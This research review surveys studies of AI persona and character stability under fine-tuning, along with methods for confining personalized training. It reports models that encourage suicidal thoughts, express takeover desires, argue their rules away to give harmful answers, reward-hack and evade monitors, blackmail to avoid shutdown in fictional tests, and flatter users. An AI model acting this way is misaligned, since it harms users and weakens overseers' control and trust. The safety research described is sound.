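"Core character" can mean a company's written specification of how its model should behave, the values the model acts on under every persona, or the default persona, understood as a pattern in the model's internal activations. Each can change without the others. A company can leave its specification unchanged while the model stops following it, and a model playing a pirate can be very far from its default persona and still refuse to explain how to poison someone.

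The written specifications limit customization. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), businesses that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but may not use that persona to make it abandon its principles. The document compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from role to role. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can change defaults such as tone, but they can't override the highest-ranking rules, many of which forbid contributing to serious harm. Both documents describe what the companies want, and only experiments can show whether a model still follows them after more training.

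### The default persona inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and generated 1,200 answers per role to a common list of questions. After discarding answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for the model acting as itself, and defined the axis as a difference:

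average activation as the default assistant − average activation over the roles

The projection of an answer's activations onto this axis shows how close the model is to its default persona while writing.

The axis might seem to be an artifact of the subtraction, but another analysis found almost the same direction without using the default assistant at all. It looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. Bards and ghosts were at one end in all three models, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the researchers then located the default assistant on this scale, it was almost at the consultants' end. They found nearly identical directions in a version of Gemma that had only been through pretraining, which suggests that the assistant is built partly from characters the model had already learned. (That comparison used text written by the finished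 model, so it may exaggerate the similarity.)

Pushing the activations toward the assistant end made the models more helpful and harmless. Pushing them away from it made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and strong pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Conversations can also move a model along the axis. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model to the assistant's region but keeps it there only loosely.

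Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, saw models drift in the opposite direction. They had seven models play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models gradually returned to their default behavior, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks, and refused harmful requests more often as they did. The two findings are compatible if practical tasks move a model toward its default persona and intimate or introspective conversations move it away.

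In all of these conversations the weights stayed fixed, so the drift ended with the conversation. Training on a persona's reward might change the default persona itself, which neither study tested. The axis could also miss an important kind of change, because it measures how much a model resembles its usual assistant rather than some other character. A reward could make the usual assistant more flattering without making it more like another character, such as a bard.

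### Whether personas share values

Even if a model can play many characters, the same preferences might guide all of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by having two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They used the choices to calculate how strongly the default persona preferred each task, then fitted a linear formula that predicted these preferences from the model's activations.

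The formula also worked, less accurately, for personas it hadn't been fitted to. An evil persona's preferences were slightly opposed to the default persona's (a correlation of −0.15), but the formula's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated with that persona's preferences at +0.24. Changing the activations along the formula's direction changed the choices of every persona tested in Gemma-3-27B. On average, the chance of picking a given task went from about 5% to about 95%.

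The personas therefore seem to share part of a mechanism for marking an option as preferred, but not the preferences themselves. In free conversation, a push in the same direction made the evil persona more evil. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a fixed set of preferences underlies all the personas, though they studied only seven in detail and could have missed one. Their results give a company no reason to assume that honesty trained into the default persona will automatically guide the others.

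### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text often requires predicting what a person would say next. In this account, later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. One can therefore predict the effect of training a model to give a certain answer by asking what sort of character would give it.

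This resembles updating a belief by Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | character 1) / P(answer | character 2)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one. The malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all programs, and the careful one in 1%. After one training example with a hole, the probability of the malicious programmer rises from 1% to 34%, and after a second it is 96%. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic, but the example shows how a few lines of bad code could affect conversations that have nothing to do with programming, since a malicious programmer is probably malicious about other things too.

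What an answer reveals about the Assistant depends on the prompt. If a user asks for insecure code to use in a security class, both programmers would supply it, so the example is weak evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why inoculation prompting works.

The same reasoning suggests that some personal rewards are safer than others. An honest assistant would be sarcastic if a system prompt asked for sarcasm, so rewarding sarcasm under that prompt should have little effect on the Assistant's honesty. Rewarding agreement with a user's false belief could do more harm, because nobody asked to be misled and the character most likely to agree is one who cares more about approval than about truth. This is an extrapolation from the theory, which Marks and colleagues aren't sure is complete. They leave open whether the network might have goals of its own and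 play the Assistant only as a means to them. Gilg and colleagues found no common preferences behind the personas, which is slight evidence against that possibility.

### When narrow training damages character broadly

The persona selection model was partly a response to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world.

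In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated this with four models and trained other copies of them on secure code for comparison. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions, on a scale where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
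| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did great damage in every case. Training on secure code did not harm the GPT models but lowered the scores of both Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points. Some of that drop may reflect incoherence rather than bad character, since Qwen3's coherence score fell from 99 to 46 out of 100 after training on secure code.

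Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training damages a model's general ability to play characters, in addition to making the Assistant a worse character. They call this damage *persona-model collapse*. They asked each model to answer a questionnaire about moral views as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times.

After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The models' consistency, measured as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers, also fell by 75% on average, so the spread of their answers roughly quadrupled.

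However, consistency also fell by 60% after training on secure code. When answers varied after secure code, they mostly moved by one point on the scale, while after insecure code they often moved by two or more. A comparison using medical advice gave similar results in two Qwen models. Good advice reduced consistency by 26%, and three harmful datasets reduced it by 38% to 47%.

For personalized training, the results with harmless data may matter more than those with insecure code, because a company that rewards thousands of harmless preferences is doing a lot of harmless fine-tuning. The experiments with harmless data suggest that this can make a model worse at staying in character. None of them involved training on personas, though, so training on many personas might instead make a model better at it.

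### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a more direct threat by training a character into gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and then rewarding the model for violating that character. The character had five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The original model favored neither America nor those cheeses, so the strength of these two preferences at any later point shows how much of the character training remains.

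For the character training, the researchers first trained the model on documents describing the rules, then fine-tuned it on answers that followed them, and finally used reinforcement learning with an AI judge that scored answers against the rules. The resulting models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

The researchers then ran a new round of reinforcement learning that rewarded detailed answers to harmful requests if the requests came in a particular format, and penalized answering them otherwise. In that format, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps, and by 120 steps they had caught up with the original model. Continuing to reward following the rules on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65% at 120 steps.

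The character delayed the harmful behavior but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm didn't cause the delay, because a model trained on a version of the character without that rule learned the behavior just as slowly.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first wrote reasoning that argued their rules didn't apply. For instance, one reasoned that a request concerned a crime but not violence. The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The character-trained models evidently retained their rules, since they kept bringing them up, but had learned to interpret them so narrowly that the rules no longer restrained them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines an answer, however, so the models may have produced these arguments after the decision. Reminding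 the models of their rules didn't bring back the earlier refusals.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one test, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the rules, which made up about a quarter of the training, didn't help. Those questions came from single-turn conversations, and the good conduct rewarded in them didn't carry over to long programming tasks.

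Parts of the character survived outside the behavior that the new rewards targeted. After training on cheating, the character-trained models still gamed simple writing tasks about half as often as the original model. After training on harmful answers, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models barely changed. Their taste in cheese mostly survived both kinds of training.

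The preference for America did not last as well. It often faded even when the later training rewarded nothing that conflicted with it, or when the judge was still rewarding adherence to the rules. One of the character-trained models also lied more after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. These side effects are closer than the harmful answers to what harmless personal rewards might cause, because no reward was pushing the model to abandon those traits.

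The study is limited because it used one fairly small model, trained each version of the character only once, and used rewards that directly opposed the rules. Hardly any real user's reward would favor harmful answers so consistently, but a milder conflict is easy to imagine. If users' ratings favor reassurance over correction, the model might learn to reassure despite a rule about honesty, by learning that reassurance doesn't count as lying.

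### Evidence that trained character lasts

Rewards can also strengthen character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) reports an OpenAI experiment that replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward good conduct. The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in settings from medicine to engineering. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant earns a higher reward for admitting that it can't verify the study.

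The new model did better than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, such as tests of cheating at programming.

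A control experiment showed that the reward caused the improvement. A model trained on the same conversations, but scored for general helpfulness and following instructions, showed no significant improvement on a representative set of ten tests. The model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven of them.

Greater caution explains only part of the gain. The new model refused in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the other model. When the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

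The new model also resisted harmful personas better. When a prompt told each model to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore personas. A company offering many personalities would want this selective resistance.

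Finally, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, as in experiments on emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Drop in a model without reinforcement learning | Drop in the model trained for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
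| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less. This comparison is weaker than the others because the model in the first column had gone through no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's habits harder to change.

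These results show that a company can strengthen honesty with a small amount of well-chosen training, which is encouraging for personalization. But they also show that a reward on 5% of the data, confined to one subject, can change the model's behavior almost everywhere. A persona's reward could easily make up that much of the training, and nothing in the experiment suggests that only good traits spread.

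### Teaching the reasons behind a character

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

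Training only on examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well and also improved behavior on a broader test.

Models that had first learned about the constitution behaved better than the others at the start of later reinforcement learning, and they were still ahead at the end. But the later rewards targeted harmlessness, so they encouraged behavior that already fit the character. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

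They also observed that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of the good conduct seems to have been tied to the character called Claude, and without that name the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about other AI systems. A company that lets customers rename its assistant should check whether the assistant still behaves well under a new name.

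In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reports less success with a similar approach. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems made it less aligned in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic conversations and tasks, alignment scores were about the same whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems.

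The studies differ in their models, documents and later training, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference to how well the rules survived opposing rewards. They compared a version with no reasons, one that appealed to the authority of the document, and one that derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Loyalty to America is an odd basis for honesty, so better reasons might have helped the rules survive better.

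Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an overall assessment, not an experiment, but Lindsey can see the results of Anthropic's training, including those it doesn't publish.

### One core or many separate habits

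If each model had a single core character, those that did better on one alignment test should usually do better on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, higher than expected by chance but very weak. A model's rank on a test of flattery would be almost useless for predicting its rank on a test of cheating.

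Some groups of tests are more closely related. The single pattern that best summarizes all the results accounts for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in randomly shuffled data. Models' scores for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with their scores on a test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with one test of deception, but at only 0.25 with the alignment tests on average. Noise in the tests would lower these correlations, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger.

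One training method can improve scores on 44 of 53 tests even if those scores are almost unrelated across existing models. Existing models differ in hundreds of ways that push various scores up or down, while the training experiment changed one thing. Similarly, exercise can improve strength, balance and sleep in most people even if strong people don't sleep especially well. The evidence therefore fits a loose collection of habits that some kinds of training can improve together better than it fits a single core that either survives or doesn't.

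This also explains the mixed evidence on whether character survives. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that it lasted in earlier studies because the later training didn't reward the opposite behavior. In their own experiments, the habits that training directly opposed did not last, while several others did. Survival therefore depends on the habit and the reward, so a company can't show that its model's character is intact by testing refusals alone.

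Most personal rewards, such as those for jokes or short answers, don't conflict with honesty or caution. On this evidence, they would probably leave most of a trained character in place but weaken it somewhat, as happened to the preference for America. Honesty toward the user seems more at risk, because many people's choices reward agreement, which conflicts with it. The personalization tax might add to the damage.

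None of these studies tested that prediction by training one model on many harmless personal rewards at once. Their results are hard to extrapolate to personalized training because the studies used a few strong rewards and applied each to many examples. Any one user's reward would be a tiny part of the total there, so the effect on character would depend mostly on what thousands of such rewards have in common.

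## Methods for confining the effects of personalized training

OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins and filtered its training data, but only after people had noticed the goblins. A company that trains one model on many personas also needs to limit habits it hasn't noticed. Of the methods in earlier sections, COVER balances rewards that score the same answer, and training on beneficial traits strengthens good conduct, but neither stops a habit rewarded under one persona from spreading to the others.

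### Anchoring the default persona

As the first section explained, the usual KL penalty compares the model with its earlier self only on the training prompts, so it can miss changes in the ordinary assistant. *Persona-preserving regularization*, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in October 2026 together with the Persona Hierarchy Model, makes the comparison under the default prompt instead. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

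−average of log π(y | training prompt, x) + average of KL( π₀(· | default prompt, x) ‖ π(· | default prompt, x) )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The first term falls as the model learns the example answers y under the persona's prompt. The second term rises if the model starts to answer differently when no persona is present. A variant called *replay* mixes the original model's answers to requests under the default prompt into the training examples.

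The table shows how often, in percent, models displayed two habits after training with and without the penalty. The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and habits trained under this prompt spread easily.

| Model and habit | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 | 61.0 | 39.4 | 4.5 |
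| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 24.5 |

Replay worked about as well. The penalty applied only under the default prompt, but it also made the habits rarer under other personas, such as a noir detective. A company might therefore not need a separate penalty for every personality it offers. However, Llama still hacked about a quarter of the problems under other prompts.

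The penalty confines a behavior without removing it. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama to give risky financial advice whenever the system prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular date, and then asked it general questions. Without the trigger, the penalty cut misaligned answers from 28–49% to 2–5%, depending on the trigger, but with the trigger the rate stayed at around 60% or higher. If a warm persona's reward taught flattery, this method could similarly leave that persona flattering its users while tests of the default persona found no flattery.

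### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the two models in the KL term and averaged over answers that the current policy writes under the default prompt. This version penalizes new habits more heavily. Suppose the original model mentions goblins in 0.1% of default answers and the new one in 4%. If we consider only whether an answer mentions goblins, the supervised penalty is 0.036 and the reversed one is 0.109.

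The method was tested on the coding task from an earlier section, where Qwen3-4B could earn full reward by writing its own test function. The table shows the average accuracy over four system prompts and the range of hacking rates across them.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 0 |
| GRPO | 44.0 | 42–55 |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3 | 0 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 23–45 |
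| GRPO with persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0–0.2 |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also most of the improvement, because it held the model close to its starting point on the prompts where it was supposed to learn. The persona-preserving penalty kept the gain. However, the gain was only about 4.5 percentage points, and the accuracy of ordinary GRPO had a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points across its three runs. The evidence that the persona-preserving penalty stops hacking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does not reduce accuracy.

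In the reinforcement learning experiments, unlike the supervised ones, the unwanted behavior also vanished under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can only reward behavior the policy produces. If the penalty discourages the exploit in general, the policy rarely produces it. Supervised examples teach the behavior whether or not the model would have produced it.

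That explanation suggests that the penalty might also stop the policy from discovering behavior that a company wants from a playful persona but that the default persona rarely shows. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, since their reinforcement learning used only the expert-programmer prompt, which doesn't ask for an unusual style. A weak penalty may be a reasonable compromise. Even at a fifth of the usual weight, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under every prompt except one that explained the exploit and encouraged it, where the rate was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

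The method also requires extra computation, because the policy has to generate answers under the default prompt and the frozen copy has to evaluate them. It preserves the default persona's faults as well as its strengths. If the frozen copy already flatters users, the penalty makes that harder to correct through training.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt but not the loss. If a company's examples of a warm persona also contain flattery, the company could add "Flatter the user" to the system prompt during training and remove that instruction before release. This is meant to teach the model to flatter only when asked.

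Two papers from October 2025 share the name *Inoculation Prompting*. The one by Tan and colleagues gives the simplest demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction and asked about other subjects, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Training with an instruction to capitalize instead taught the model Spanish but not the capitals.

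Training puts less pressure on the model to change in general when the prompt already produces the trait, so the instruction must elicit that trait. Wichers and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* that prompts which elicited a trait more strongly before training suppressed it better afterward. A developer can test how strongly a prompt elicits a trait before running any training. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often failed to elicit any, possibly because safety training made the models refuse.

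Inoculation prompting can have a large effect when it works. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also used the method on deployed models, in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

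Inoculation prompting did much worse in the reinforcement learning comparison above. The inoculation prompt explained the exploit and permitted it, and the model then used the exploit under prompts that didn't mention it. Its accuracy ended up close to the untrained model's.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model still has the trait, and the original instruction may not be the only way to bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for the model's name in the same answer format as the 90 examples. With no system prompt, the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models claimed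 to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

Other prompts also revived the character, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers in some of the trained models and never in others. This is a particular concern for a product that offers a choice of personalities, because its system prompts consist largely of instructions like "be funny".

Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it was misaligned only under the exact inoculation prompt, where 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. When another model had written them, the rate under that prompt was 21.6%. However, training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B.

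Inoculation can also suppress traits that the developer wants. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model may tie everything it learns to any prompt that accompanies all the training examples. In some of their experiments, the traits weakened once the researchers removed the prompt, even when the prompt was irrelevant. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases brought back the wanted traits, but usually some of the unwanted ones too. A persona's system prompt is also fixed, so a useful skill learned under it might partly disappear when a user switches personas.

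Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both problems with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers repeated these examples, which made up 5% of the data, until they filled a quarter of the training, and paired them with many different ordinary prompts. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

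The clean examples must not contain the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues included answers that did, the trait spread much more. Leaving clean answers among the inoculated ones did little harm. A company should therefore add an answer to the clean set only if it is confident that the answer lacks the trait, which is easier to judge for goblins than for subtle flattery.

### Sycophancy resists inoculation

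One of those six setups involved sycophancy, and inoculation with clean examples reduced it too. But a less sycophantic answer doesn't necessarily correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on math problems where the user proposed a wrong answer. Placing the inoculation prompt after the user's message cut agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, yet the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of answers in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

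Agreeing with the user is the habit that many users' rewards are most likely to encourage. Inoculation trains a model to avoid a behavior by default, but correcting someone also requires knowing and stating the right answer. So rewarding corrections directly looks more promising than inoculating against flattery.

### Instructions that users can't type

Users can type an English inoculation prompt, so two teams replaced it with a new token that exists only inside the model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a quarantine mode, marked by the token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, versus 49% for a model without this preparation.

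Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the same test. The boundary was also imperfect, since telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%. The results didn't carry over reliably to models of other sizes. In reinforcement learning on risky advice, both methods usually confined the misbehavior to its context, although ordinary inoculation failed in at least one run.

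In November 2026, Africa and Holmes trained a token on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, while freezing the rest of the model. They then used the token as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained this way on dangerous sports advice, typing the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after inoculation with clean examples.

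The trait remained in the model and returned when the researchers put the token back. An automated search for strange strings of text also recovered part of it in two of the three models. The method hardly reduced sycophancy. Qwen endorsed wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation, and the rate in OLMo, another open model, was slightly higher with the token than without it. Hiding the instruction stops users from triggering a trait but can't contain one that has already become part of the model's default behavior.

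### Training a part of the model to throw away

Deleting the weights that learned a behavior would be more thorough than hiding the behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two small sets of neurons to a model before reinforcement learning and deleted one of them afterward. When an automatic monitor flagged an answer as cheating, training updated only the set that would be deleted. All other answers updated both sets.

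In a test on arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-8B could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one of them. Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to cheat in another way about 26% of the time. A penalty on the word "goblin" might similarly teach a model to write "imp". With the disposable neurons, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the rate of honest solutions rose about 16 percentage points above the starting model's.

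The method requires a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behavior, and it works best with an additional training task that offers no way to cheat. It may also remove desired traits. Africa and Holmes found that it confined dangerous advice better than their token did, but Gemma added historical background, a desired trait, in only 13% of its answers on sports, compared with 89% with the token.

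A company could keep the extra weights that make a persona playful and load them only for the people who chose that persona. Deleting them would be the wrong remedy, since those people should still get the playfulness.

### Separate weights for each user

Training a separate adapter for each user confines the effects of that user's rewards to their own adapter. Because this separation is part of the design, it contains even habits that nobody has noticed and doesn't depend on a monitor or a well-chosen prompt.

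*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much storage is needed to give each user a separate LoRA, the most common type of adapter. One existing method, applied to Llama-2-7B, uses 4.19 million parameters per user, or about 8.4 megabytes. That adds up to 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users and about 840 terabytes for 100 million. A large company could store this, but it would also have to load the right adapter for every conversation.

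The alternative design learns a shared collection of adjustments from one group of users, then freezes it. Each new user gets only eight numbers that help adapt the model to their history. Total storage for 1,024 users falls to about 151 megabytes, and the design outperformed separate adapters on all six tasks tested. New users can't affect one another, but isolation is weaker than with separate adapters because any undesirable behavior in the shared collection could reach all of them.

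Sharing works partly because different users' adapters have much in common. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions, out of roughly 4,000, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of users whose data wasn't used to find them. Some of this overlap must come from the tasks, such as tagging movies. But if many users reward the model for agreeing with them, their adapters could all learn to do so, and isolating the adapters wouldn't help.

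Isolation also doesn't protect Ana from her own adapter. *CSULoRA* (2026) notes that small adapters can alter a model's refusals and that fine-tuning on even benign user data can weaken safety. Mixing safety examples into each adapter's training could counter this, but *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes it as often impractical, because developers may lack good safety data or may no longer have access to the original training data. The company that built the model probably has the safety data, but checking the results would be harder. Testing each of a million adapters on 1,000 questions would produce a billion answers to grade. Sui and colleagues measured only how well the models did on personal tasks, so their results can't show whether the models stayed safe.

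### Personalization in context only

A company can avoid spillover through weights by personalizing the model only with text in the prompt, such as a profile or a few past messages.

Giving the model a user's history instead of training a private adapter may cause only a modest loss in quality. On movie tagging, Sui and colleagues measured 61.9% accuracy with private adapters, 55.2% when the model received relevant items from the user's history, and 47.0% with no personalization. On news categories, using the history was slightly more accurate than using adapters, at 81.7% against 80.1%. These are narrow tasks with an old model, but a similar result appeared earlier in this report for writing titles, where a few examples in the prompt beat every personal reward model tested.

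This approach doesn't prevent the sycophancy that profiles and memories can cause, and users can break a prompted persona more easily than a trained one. Spillover can also return if the company later trains on Ana's conversations with her profile deleted, because the model may learn to treat everyone like Ana.

### Limits on what users may change

These methods don't specify which preferences a company should accept. Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed three tiers of limits in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024). Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, for example on illegal content. Companies and other organizations would add their own restrictions and requirements. Users could then personalize the model within those limits.

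The proposal suits clear cases, such as a user who wants help with a violent crime. It is harder to apply to flattery, which is legal. Companies would usually decide whether to allow it, and they may profit from it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reportedly won internal tests because users came back more often.

Critics often object that fixed limits impose one group's values on everybody. People disagree about how an assistant should discuss religion or sex, and a government could use the top tier for censorship. Kirk and colleagues favor personalization partly because small groups of annotators and developers currently shape what everyone gets, but their tiers would give some of that power to legislators and executives. Narrow limits reduce this problem, because a rule against helping someone hurt others is easier to justify than a rule about good taste. Having no limits wouldn't be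 neutral either, because in a shared model the most heavily rewarded preferences can affect the responses given to people who don't hold them.

A company could also limit which preferences it turns into rewards. It might train on Ana's taste for short answers but not on her approval of answers that endorse her opinions. This would require separating style from content, which is difficult. Training models to be warm, for example, also made them less accurate. Writing the limit down as a rule isn't enough either. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking rules, the models learned to argue that the rules didn't apply.

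The table compares the main options.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-preserving penalty | Habits spreading from one persona to others | Fine-tuning of two small models, reinforcement learning of one | Extra computation; fine-tuned habits remain under the trained persona |
| Ordinary KL penalty | Drift on the training prompts | Stopped reward hacking in one small model | Lost most of the accuracy gain |
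| Inoculation prompting | Unwanted traits learned along with wanted ones | Many fine-tuning experiments and use at Anthropic; mixed results in reinforcement learning | Developer must name the trait; similar prompts can revive it |
| Learned tokens | Users typing the inoculation prompt | Experiments on models with 27 to 550 billion parameters, with mixed results | Trait stays hidden in the model; little help with sycophancy |
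| Disposable neurons | Bad behavior that a monitor only partly detects | Reinforcement learning of models up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning of one with 32 billion | Needs a monitor; may delete wanted traits |
| Adapter per user | Spillover between users | Isolation follows from the design; safety untested in the storage study | About 8.4 megabytes per user; separate safety checks |
| Context only | Spillover through weights | Follows from the design | Personas break more easily; profiles can increase sycophancy |
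| Tiered limits | Harmful preferences | A policy proposal, not an experiment | Somebody has to choose and enforce the limits |
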